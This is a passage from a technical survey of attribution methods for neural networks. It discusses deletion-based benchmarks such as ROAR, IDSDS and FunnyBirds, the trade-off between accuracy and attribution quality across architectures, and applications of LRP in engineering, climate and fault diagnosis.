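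Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods such as LRP do not give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model, but this is true only if a correct explanation has to describe the signal in the data. The contribution of −2 for x₂ is faithful to the model, because setting x₂ to zero changes the prediction from 0.5 to 2.5. If x₂ comes from a sensor that might break, an engineer needs to know that the model depends on it, and a score of zero would hide this. A scientist who wants to know where the signal appears needs the pattern, which the weights alone cannot provide.

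Restricting the model so that its weights match the pattern would reduce accuracy. Suppose y is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model without negative weights ignores x₂ and gives x₁ a weight of 1/4. Its attributions fall only on the feature that carries the signal, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0 for the unrestricted model and 0.33 for a model that always predicts zero.

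## Attribution quality and accuracy compared across architectures

Theorems and small examples show what a restriction makes possible, but not how much it improves attributions on real images or how much it reduces accuracy. Measuring both effects requires a test that scores different networks on one scale. Researchers designed most deletion tests to compare attribution methods on a single network, and they become unreliable when the network also changes.

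### Unfamiliar images and different output scales

In a deletion test, the network has to classify images unlike any in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this affects accuracy by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the fall came mainly from the unfamiliar input. If one architecture tolerates deleted pixels better than another, the difference in their deletion scores reflects this tolerance as well as the quality of their attributions.

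Networks also differ in the scale of their outputs. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a score of 2, a probability of 88%, and deleting the top-ranked patch lowers the score to 1, or 73%. A second network's scores are twice as large. Its attributions rank the patches identically, but the same deletion lowers the probability only from 98% to 88%. The first network's attributions would score higher on a test that measures the fall in probability, at 15 points against 10.

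Böhle and colleagues reduced this problem by testing only the 250 images that a network classified correctly with the most confidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) object in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that such images may not represent the rest.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on how one replaces the deleted pixels, for example by adding noise or by filling the gap with plausible content.

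### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the method has identified the informative pixels.

Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the informative features last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative features.

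On three collections of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a related method did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Averaging the squares of SmoothGrad's noisy gradients, or taking their variance, did much better than random.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the network being tested is then no longer the one that produced the attributions. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them. A correct attribution marks that pixel, but after it is removed, the retrained network can use the other one, and its accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing features in several stages, so that accuracy eventually drops when all the copies are gone.

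If an attribution method marks the outline of an object, deleting those pixels leaves its shape visible, and the retrained network can also learn to recognise the class from that shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

ROAR has another drawback when used to compare architectures. Accuracy after retraining depends on how well each architecture learns from incomplete images, which is separate from the quality of its attributions.

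### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues, who had earlier studied networks without bias terms, designed a test that avoids these problems by deleting only one part of the image at a time. They divide each photograph into a grid of 16 patches. For each patch m, they add up the attributions inside it, giving Aₘ, and measure how much the class score f falls when they set the patch to zero:

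Dₘ = f(x) − f(x without patch m)

The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation r between the two lists, averaged over N images:

IDSDS = (1/N) Σ r( (A₁, …, A₁₆), (D₁, …, D₁₆) )

A score of 1 means the attributions rank the patches in the order of their effects, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

For example, take an image with only four patches. Deleting them one at a time lowers the class score by 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.2, where the negative number means that the score rises. The attributions in the same patches are 5, 0.4, 1 and 0.1. The deletions give the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attributions give 1, 3, 2 and 4. Two patches are off by one place each, so the squared differences sum to 2, and the rank correlation is

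r = 1 − 6·2 / (4·(4² − 1)) = 0.8

Doubling all the network's outputs would double the drops but not change their order, so the score is comparable between networks with different output scales.

Hesse and colleagues fine-tune each network for 30 epochs on ImageNet, with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, so that images with a missing patch are not unusual inputs for it. The patch's position does not depend on the image or its class, so the network cannot use it to predict the class. Each fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each method.

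The fine-tuning changes the network being studied, but apparently not by much. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images without the patch whose removal does the most harm, it rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, which suggests that the network learned to handle blank patches. The probabilities that the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

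*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Attributions must predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and the model must have trained on inputs changed in that way. The single-deletion score meets the second condition but is more lenient on the first, since a map that ranks the patches correctly scores 1 even if all its magnitudes are wrong.

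### Scores on ImageNet

The table shows some of Hesse and colleagues' results. The uniform version of Integrated Gradients averages over random baseline images instead of using an all-zero one.

| Network | Attribution method | Single-deletion score | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 76.92% |
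| ResNet-50 | Input×Gradient | 0.07 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, uniform | 0.255 | 76.92% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.314 | 75.81% |
| BagNet-33 | Built-in | 0.797 | 68.37% |

A correlation of 0.255 is weak. As a rough guide, if attributions and drops followed a joint normal distribution, the map would rank two random patches correctly about 59% of the time. The figure would be 61% for the B-cos network, which rewards weights that align with their input, and 80% for BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small patches.

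Hesse and colleagues conclude that inherently interpretable models outperform standard ones in attribution quality by a large margin. This is true of BagNet-33, which was also 8.6 points less accurate than ResNet-50. The B-cos network was only 1.1 points less accurate than ResNet-50, but its attributions were only slightly better than those of the best general method.

SmoothGrad made both methods in the table worse, which agrees with the ROAR results. Its cleaner-looking maps are therefore not evidence of better attributions, at least for ranking patches.

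Ignoring the sign of the attributions also lowered the scores of the better methods. For uniform Integrated Gradients, the score fell from 0.255 to 0.125. Earlier deletion tests had favoured absolute values, which Hesse and colleagues traced to the tests' use of a single map, computed for the intact image, even after most of the image has been deleted. Recomputing the map after each deletion improved the scores of the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which then outperformed the absolute-value versions.

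### Depth, width, normalisation and biases

Hesse and colleagues then applied many attribution methods to networks that differ from ResNet-50 in one or more design choices. They published these scores only as plots, so the table gives the direction of the change.

| Network | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Scores compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55% | Higher |
| ResNet-101 | 77.90% | Lower |
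| ResNet-152 | 78.78% | Lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47% | Lower for almost all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.14% | Higher for all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or biases | 73.28% | Higher still for almost all methods |
| VGG-16 | 72.07% | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 82.74% | Lower |

The earlier accuracy figures for ResNet-50 did not include the accuracy lost by removing batch normalisation. Results for the two networks without it put that loss at 1.8 points, and removing the remaining biases lowers accuracy by another 1.9.

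Removing the biases makes Input×Gradient satisfy completeness, so that method was likely to improve, but almost all the others improved as well. It is less clear why batch normalisation lowers the scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the cause could be its biases or the normalisation itself. Experiments with VGG networks gave the same results for depth, batch normalisation and biases.

Almost all methods did worse when they attributed the class probability instead of the score that enters the softmax. This is partly because the test measures the drop in the class score, while the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. A patch that supports another class can get a large negative attribution for the probability even if deleting it leaves the class score unchanged.

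Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and found that more accurate networks tended to score lower. They describe this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth lowered the score more than adding width.

The plot is weak evidence for a general law. Of the 11 networks that Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned, nine are ResNets or derive from one. BagNet-33 has by far the highest score and the lowest accuracy, so it strongly influences the overall pattern. It also gained 4.2 points of accuracy from fine-tuning, more than any other network, which suggests its original training could have been better. The networks differ in size and training as well as in architecture, so the plot can't isolate the effect of a restriction.

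### What a single deletion can measure

Deleting one patch is an easy test for a network that adds up evidence from patches. Blanking a 56-pixel-wide square in a 224-pixel photograph changes only the evidence BagNet-33 gets from the 33-pixel patches that overlap the square. The class score therefore drops by roughly the total evidence in the square, though not exactly, because some patches cross the square's edge and blank patches can also provide evidence. BagNet-33's design thus largely guaranteed a high score on this test. Predicting the effect of a deletion is still a useful property, but a BagNet has it because it cannot combine evidence from distant parts of an image.

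The test also gives low scores to some reasonable attributions on networks that can combine evidence. For example, at the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the function max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃ has Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Deleting x₁ or x₂ alone changes nothing, because the other still provides the maximum, while deleting x₃ lowers the output by 0.1. The Shapley values satisfy every axiom from the first section, but their rank correlation with these drops is −1. Photographs contain many such duplicates, such as the two headlights of a car.

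Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore combinations of patches, but argue that every explanation simplifies the model and that there is no single correct level of simplicity.

The low scores of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer show that the usual methods predict single deletions badly on these networks, not that the networks are impossible to explain by this standard. One can delete each of the 16 patches in turn, record the drop and use the drops as the attribution. This map would score exactly 1 on every network, and computing it takes 17 forward passes, fewer than the gradient evaluations that Integrated Gradients usually needs. An engineer who only needs to know the effect of deleting large patches can therefore measure it directly and keep the more accurate network. For thousands of small regions, direct measurement becomes slow, and an architecture that provides the answer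 in one pass has an advantage.

The score ranks methods similarly when its details change. Replacing deleted patches with random noise or a blurred image, and fine-tuning the networks to match, gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so their attributions contained almost no information about the effects of these smaller regions.

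### FunnyBirds

An artificial dataset allows more realistic deletions. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each species with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Researchers can remove a part by redrawing the bird without it, which leaves no blank square. Half of the training pictures had random parts missing, so incomplete birds were within the training distribution.

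The single-deletion score is the rank correlation between the attributions of the five parts and the effects of removing them. Hesse and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relation. Their overall score averages it with two other measures, one for whether a map marks all the relevant parts and no others, and one for whether maps for different classes mark the right parts.

| Network | Attribution method | Accuracy | Single deletion | Overall |
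|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 99% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 100% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 100% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 98% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | A form of LRP | 98% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 without biases | Input×Gradient | 99% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 96% | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| BagNet-33 | Built-in | 100% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
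| ProtoPNet | Built-in | 94% | 0.24 | 0.48 |

BagNet-33 had the best overall score with no loss of accuracy. The species differ in small separate parts, so a network that adds up local evidence can solve the task. On ImageNet the same restriction made the network much less accurate, which suggests that its effect on accuracy depends on the task.

On single deletion, RISE applied to the vision transformer did slightly better than BagNet-33. RISE hides random areas of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output. Two training runs of the same network could differ by about 0.03 on this measure, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.76 is too small to show which is better. Still, the result shows that an unrestricted transformer can match a BagNet on this test, given enough computation for the explanation. It also conflicts with the vision transformer's low scores on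 ImageNet.

The gain from removing biases was 0.01, less than the variation between runs. The B-cos network improved on ResNet-50 but lost four points of accuracy. It was also more sensitive to objects in the background.

ProtoPNet explains a classification by matching parts of the image with stored patches from training images. Its score of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5, so the parts it marked as important tended to matter least. Hesse and colleagues had to convert its matches into part scores, and they advise caution when comparing different kinds of explanation. But a direct check of 1,000 matches also gave poor results, with only 510 linking image patches that showed the same part of a bird.

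### Disagreement between tests

Which attribution method scores best often depends on the test. Hesse and colleagues applied four tests to the same ResNet-50 architecture. The columns have different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Attribution method | Gradual deletion | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | Single deletion, fine-tuned | FunnyBirds single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
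| Input×Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.545 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |

Grad-CAM scored best on both tests that use unfamiliar images, but scored below uniform Integrated Gradients after fine-tuning. RISE did almost as well as Grad-CAM in gradual deletion, but much worse when only one patch was missing.

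*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of disagreement in a much larger comparison. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 attribution methods, 20 quality measures, and both images and three-dimensional data. For some methods, including Input×Gradient, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Agreement was much better for others, such as Expected Gradients, which also ranked best overall.

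The amount of disagreement was similar for convolutional networks and transformers, so choosing one family over the other would not remove it. LATEC did not include networks designed for attribution. Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or the variance method, although the variance method had scored highly on ROAR.

The disagreement is less surprising because researchers use "faithfulness" to mean many different things. Sarpong and Commey list several measures that are not equivalent, including how much the output drops after removing the top features and how much output remains after keeping only those features. Some studies even score methods on completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies by construction.

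### Rankings on newer architectures

An attribution method that works well on one architecture can fail on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks that use attention, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's bounding box. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. Hesse and colleagues had found fairly stable rankings across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but they used a deletion test and fewer architectures.

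Grad-CAM's top pixel was inside the box in 98% of the photographs on ResNet-50, but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. A random pixel would be inside the box in about 61%, because the boxes are large and usually central. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the attribution inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's share was 58% on ResNet-50 and 27% on EfficientViT-B2, while a random map's would be 18%. No method exceeded 60% on any network. SmoothGrad had the best average rank in the box test but did badly in both ROAR and the single-deletion test, so a method can locate the object well and still predict the effect of deletions badly.

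Nishankar and colleagues' main faithfulness test could not distinguish the methods. It changes 224 random pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlates the total attribution of those pixels with the change in output. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, probably because of the test's setup. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image, and 20 samples of two unrelated quantities give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is almost exactly the variation the researchers observed. They had also removed the signs of the attributions. The test therefore provides no evidence that the methods are equally faithful.

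The eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of size, as Nishankar and colleagues point out. The comparison is still a good reason to repeat any test of an attribution method on the architecture an engineer intends to use.

### Changing the structure without changing the task

Comparing versions of one network gives clearer evidence about a restriction's effect. Rieger, Chormai and colleagues did this in an early study of small image classifiers, *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*. They suspected that attribution maps for different classes look alike because the classes share most of their internal features. To separate the classes, they divided the neurons of the last dense layers into one group per class. They removed all connections between groups in one version and only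 penalized those connections during training in another.

Neither removing the connections nor adding the penalty noticeably reduced accuracy on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, removing the connections lowered accuracy from 83.02% to 71.75%, whereas accuracy was 84.20% with the penalty. The penalty made the attribution maps for the two most likely classes differ more under two of the three attribution methods, one of them a form of LRP. It had no significant effect on gradient maps, which depend only on the function the network computes and not on how it computes it.

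More distinct maps are not necessarily more faithful, since two random maps would also differ. In a second experiment, Rieger and colleagues used a task where they knew which images the map should mark. They placed three images side by side, two of the same class and one of another, and trained recurrent networks to name the majority class while reading the row from left to right in narrow strips. A good map should mark the two matching images.

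The simplest network put too much relevance on the last strips it read. Networks with convolutions and LSTM gates marked the right images more reliably. They were also more accurate, with 99.26% on digits and 93.33% on clothing, compared with 98.12% and 90.00% for the simplest network, and they used slightly fewer parameters. In this case, a structure suited to the data improved both accuracy and attribution.

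### The dispute over a general trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. She wrote that when the data consist of meaningful features, as in credit or criminal records, complex models often do little better than simple ones once the data are carefully prepared. She also objected to using post-hoc explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere.

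Results for additive models on tabular data support her first argument, especially when the models include pairwise terms. Her second argument applies to explanations of a whole model. An attribution for a single input can be exact without reproducing the model, as in a network without biases, but it answers a narrower question.

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko, Nov and Stoyanovich compared models in two areas of public policy and tested how well people understood them, for example by asking participants to predict a model's output or name its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also no general advantage for interpretable models. People could understand opaque models about as well, and more information about a model sometimes confused them.

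This result does not contradict the negative relation that Hesse and colleagues found on ImageNet, because it concerns how well people understand a model, while theirs concerns how faithful its attributions are. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to design, illustrates how explanations can be easy to read but inaccurate, since its explanations did badly on FunnyBirds.

In vision, the evidence suggests that some restrictions lower accuracy, but not that a given gain in attribution quality always requires the same loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, limiting the receptive field to 33 pixels reduced accuracy far more than removing batch normalisation and biases did, while converting convolutional networks to B-cos form reduced it very little.

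Varying one restriction within the same architecture shows its effect more directly than comparing different networks. Böhle and colleagues came close to this by training the same B-cos network on CIFAR-10 with different values of B, but they measured localisation, not whether the attributions better predicted the effect of deletions.

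## Restricted networks in engineering

Most engineering teams that compute attributions train a small convolutional network because it is accurate enough, not because it suits attribution. LRP and Grad-CAM already support its convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers. The teams' results show how useful attributions from simple networks can be, but rarely show how much accuracy a stronger network would have added.

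### Part designs

Small changes to a part's shape can make automated assembly much cheaper. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Schönhof, Werner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a part that a simple bowl feeder can sort for about €5,000, where a less suitable shape could require a camera-guided robot for about €200,000. The paper's networks take a part as voxels (small cubes in a three-dimensional grid) and rate how easily a machine could separate it from other parts, grip it and turn it the right way round.

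Automation experts had rated only about 200 parts, too few to train a network from scratch without overfitting. Schönhof and colleagues so first trained a large part of a simple convolutional network to reproduce 10,000 unlabelled designs, then trained it on the ratings. They could apply LRP unchanged because a three-dimensional convolution still computes weighted sums. They also applied the gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides random parts of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

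The paper reports no accuracy for the network, compares it with no stronger one, and evaluates the maps only by visual inspection. It also notes that a highlighted region doesn't tell the designer what is wrong with it. With a design file, an engineer could check the maps much better by filling in a hole or removing a tab and having the network rate the part again. The edited part would still be realistic, unlike a photograph with a blank square. This test would show which features the network uses to imitate the experts, but not whether the part would jam a real feeder.

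### Scans of fibre-reinforced polymer

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image. In *Applying Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation on U-Net Architectures*, Weinberger, Fröhler and colleagues (2025) explain the segmentation of a fibre-reinforced polymer for non-destructive testing, and also show their method on pedestrians and lungs. U-Net is a standard segmentation network that shrinks the image, enlarges it again, and copies early feature maps across to later layers. They adapted LRP to an already trained U-Net, so they didn't choose its layers for explainability.

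A standard U-Net suits LRP fairly well because it concatenates the copied feature maps with the later ones instead of adding them. This avoids the near-cancellation that can occur at a ResNet's skip connections. The next convolution receives the copied values as ordinary inputs.

The number of outputs is a bigger problem. A segmented image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 outputs, and explaining each one separately would take as many backward passes. Weinberger and colleagues instead propagate the whole output image back at once. LRP's rules are linear in the relevance they distribute, so the result is the sum of all the separate maps. This is fast, but an input pixel that supports one fibre and counts against another can end up with a score near zero. To find out why the network marked one fibre, an inspector needs to start the backward pass from that fibre's pixels alone.

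Weinberger and colleagues display the scores with a threshold and a logarithmic scale because the raw values are hard to see. On a logarithmic scale, scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally far apart, so the colours are not proportional to the contributions.

### Motor faults

Motor diagnosis is the most common of these applications. In *A Study on the Effectiveness of Current Data*, Han, Park and Hong (2021) mainly examined whether a motor's electric current reveals mechanical faults. They used LRP with LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, according to the survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024). LeNet is much older than LRP, so its designers can't have chosen its layers to suit LRP. The choice of sensor can matter more than the architecture. In *Performance of vibration and current signals*, models reached nearly 100% accuracy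 from vibration but only 87.41% from current, even after manual feature extraction.

*Interpretable convolutional neural network* also applies LRP to a convolutional network, which reads images of an induction motor's vibration frequencies over time. *An explainable intelligence fault diagnosis framework for rotating machinery* departs from the usual pattern by modifying a standard convolutional network to control which features it learns. The modified network reached 100% test accuracy, so no other model could be more accurate on that test set. The paper scores the explanations by giving the network only the highlighted part of each input. Average Drop measures how far the network's confidence falls, and Average Increase measures how often it rises.

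The most careful check of the explanations is in Mey and Neufeld's *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection* (2022). They used data from vibration sensors on a motor's drive train that had imbalances of various strengths attached. Their plain network, with two convolutional blocks and two dense layers, classified 99.66% of the test recordings correctly, compared with a previous best of 98.2%. They did not train a larger network for comparison.

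Nobody can tell by looking at a vibration spectrum which parts should matter, so Mey and Neufeld also built a dataset in which the relevant parts are known. Each signal contains a tone of rising frequency. In one class, they cut off the tone's peaks, which adds lines to the spectrum at multiples of the tone's frequency. They also added two constant tones to both classes. A good attribution map should mark the extra lines but not the constant tones, which can't distinguish the classes.

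Networks classified these signals perfectly, but each explanation method had a weakness:

- LRP marked the extra lines but also the constant tones.
- Grad-CAM ignored the constant tones. For the class without cut-off peaks, however, it highlighted areas that contained no information about the class.
- A version of LIME that swaps frequency bands between the classes marked almost nothing irrelevant, but its bands were broad and it produced one map for a whole class instead of one per recording.

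LRP failed because of the rule and baseline Mey and Neufeld used. They applied the basic rule in every layer, which in a ReLU network is essentially Input×Gradient. A loud tone has a large input value, so it gets a large score unless its gradient is close to zero. The baseline is an all-zero spectrum, and a constant tone may really contribute to the output when compared with silence. If the baseline were a typical healthy recording, it would contain the same tone, and the tone's score would be close to zero. This rule and baseline were therefore a poor choice for finding class differences, but the test does not show how well a composite of LRP rules would do.

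Changing the input representation had a large effect on the attribution maps for the real recordings. An imbalance causes vibration at the speed of rotation, which is 20 Hz for a motor at 1,200 revolutions per minute and 40 Hz at 2,400. Order analysis divides each frequency by the current speed, so the imbalance always appears at order 1. With ordinary frequencies, LRP mainly marked constant resonances of the test rig. With orders, it clearly marked the first and second orders for the imbalance class, as physics would suggest. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points to 98.49%. An engineer might well accept this loss, but the result comes from one dataset, and the maps for the real recordings have no known correct answer.

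### Architecture-caused artefacts in geospatial maps

A relevance map can contain patterns that come from the network's structure rather than the data. Landt-Hayen, Rath and colleagues (2023), in *Fact or Artifact?*, studied this with monthly maps of sea surface temperature from 1880 to 2021. They trained models on 832 maps and validated them on 209. The models had to distinguish El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a climate cycle in the tropical Pacific. All of them did this easily, so the researchers chose the architectures to compare their explanations rather than for accuracy.

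They compared a dense network, a convolutional network and an echo state network. The last of these reads a map one column at a time and updates an internal state:

x(t) = (1 − α)·x(t − 1) + α·tanh(W·u(t) + V·x(t − 1) + b)

Here u(t) is the current column and α is the leak rate, which sets how quickly the state changes. W, V and b are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer.

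The echo state network's LRP maps had horizontal stripes. Each row of the image always enters through the same random input weights, so some rows get more relevance in every column. When Landt-Hayen and colleagues fed in the image row by row, the stripes became vertical. The stripes also differed slightly between training runs. Both findings suggest that the stripes are an artefact of the network rather than a feature of the ocean.

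The maps also had a bright spot between South Africa and Antarctica, which readers could easily mistake for a climatic connection. With a small leak rate, each column gets about the same total relevance, but only ocean points can receive it. If columns with 80 and 20 ocean points each get a total of 1, their points score 0.0125 and 0.05 on average, respectively. The columns between South Africa and Antarctica contain the fewest ocean points, so their scores are the highest.

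The leak rate α creates another problem. LRP passes relevance back from the last column to the first, and roughly e^(−αT) of it remains after T columns. With 100 columns and α = 0.2, almost none reaches the first half of the image, and the network's accuracy falls to chance because it retains almost nothing from that half. With α = 0.005, the network weights the columns almost equally, but about 63% of the relevance is left over at the first column. Landt-Hayen and colleagues absorb this remainder with an extra column of ones, which they omit from the displayed map. The map therefore accounts for only about 37% of the output.

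Keeping only the ocean points, shuffling them and feeding them to the network in pieces of equal size removed the stripes and the bright spot. This and other remedies were tested on artificial images with two squares. The left square is positive in one class and negative in the other, and the right square is the same in both. All the networks in the table classified these images perfectly. L1 is a training penalty that pushes small weights to zero.

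| Network | Validation error (mean squared) | Relevance on the two squares | Left square's share of that | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, no penalty | 0.053 | 7% | 48% | 19,205 |
| Dense, L1 penalty | 0.002 | 92% | 100% | 19,205 |
| Convolutional, L1 penalty | 0.008 | 40% | 98% | 2,223 |
| Echo state, equal pieces | 0.180 | 7% | 50% | 301 |

The L1 penalty made the dense network more accurate and moved nearly all its relevance to the square that determines the class. The echo state network couldn't use this penalty, and it assigned half of the squares' relevance to the irrelevant one on the right. Landt-Hayen and colleagues still regard its maps as more explanatory because they mark every feature in the image and might reveal distant climate connections. This argument is weak because the right-hand square has no connection to the class.

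The convolutional network also produced its own artefact, a pattern of square patches, which Landt-Hayen and colleagues trace to its shared kernel weights. If a 3 by 3 kernel moves three pixels at a time, for example, each pixel always lines up with the same position in the kernel, so the pattern of weights repeats across the map. The grid in the B-cos chest X-ray maps also came from the way convolutions step across the image. Such patterns can be faithful to the network's computation and still mislead anyone who mistakes them for features of the data.

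Even without artefacts, attribution maps can differ between training runs of the same network. On the real temperature data, the dense network without a penalty learned one of two solutions, depending on its random starting weights. Both classified the temperature maps successfully, but one relied strongly on the part of the Pacific that defines El Niño, and the other used only temperatures elsewhere. A scientist who trained only one network could have drawn either conclusion about that region's importance, so it is worth comparing attribution maps from several training runs before interpreting any of them.

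### LRP depends on the model's structure

LRP needs the weights and activations of every layer and a rule for each type of layer. Model-agnostic methods such as LIME work on any type of model because they need only its inputs and outputs. The predictive-maintenance literature sometimes describes LRP as model-agnostic, as Cummins and colleagues do in their review, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), another review, correctly presents LRP as a method for neural networks.

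As evidence, Cummins and colleagues cite work at the particle physics laboratory CERN, which they describe as applying LRP to nearest-neighbour models, random forests and convolutional networks. But in *Investigating Failure Patterns in Particle Accelerator Infrastructures with Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), Cartier-Michaud, Felsberger and colleagues show explanations only for a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. They use the nearest-neighbour model and the random forest only to compare accuracy. The support vector machine computes a single weighted sum, so LRP's basic rule applies to it directly.

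The mistake also affects how Cummins and colleagues interpret Mey and Neufeld's comparison of three methods. The comparison doesn't support the suggestion by Cummins and colleagues that Grad-CAM's success could mean that model-specific methods outperform model-agnostic ones. LRP is also model-specific, as Mey and Neufeld state, but it marked more irrelevant features than the modified LIME, the only model-agnostic method of the three.

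The distinction matters when a company buys a monitoring system. If the supplier provides only the predictions, the customer can use LIME or delete parts of the input, but can't compute LRP. If the supplier replaces a convolutional network with a random forest, the existing LRP code won't work on it. Someone could rewrite the forest as a layered network, but the scores would depend on how they rewrote it.

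### What suits engineering and what doesn't

Engineers often have very few examples of failure, which favours small networks. Cartier-Michaud and colleagues tried to predict one type of power converter alarm at CERN from earlier alarms, with seven examples for training and three for testing. The best convolutional network predicted all three without a false alarm, while a random forest predicted none. With only three test examples, the 95% confidence interval for the network's detection rate extends down to 29%. In cross-validation, the same network scored 0.68 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of failures detected with the share of failure predictions that are correct.

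Small datasets also make overall accuracy misleading. Felsberger, one of the CERN researchers, gives the example of 144 car tyre measurements, eight of which show too much wear. A model that classifies every tyre as acceptable is right 94% of the time but has an F1 score of zero.

Known physics is a greater advantage because engineers can check a map against it. An imbalance appears at the speed of rotation, and a bearing's geometry determines the frequencies at which its defects appear. Engineers can also plant a fault signature and see whether the map highlights it. Cartier-Michaud and colleagues planted an artificial precursor among 43 real alarm signals. Their networks learned it from fewer than ten examples, and the explanations identified the correct signal. But the explanations for the real alarms were ambiguous and hard to interpret, so passing a planted test is necessary but does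 not guarantee useful explanations of real faults.

Engineers also need to locate a problem. A frequency can identify a component, and a highlighted surface can show a designer where to look. Attribution must also be fast if a monitoring system has to explain each alarm as it occurs. *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data Using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2021) compared methods on models that predict credit card fraud and the loss of telephone customers. LRP took 1 to 2 seconds on a laptop, compared with 22 seconds for LIME and 108 seconds for an estimate of Shapley values.

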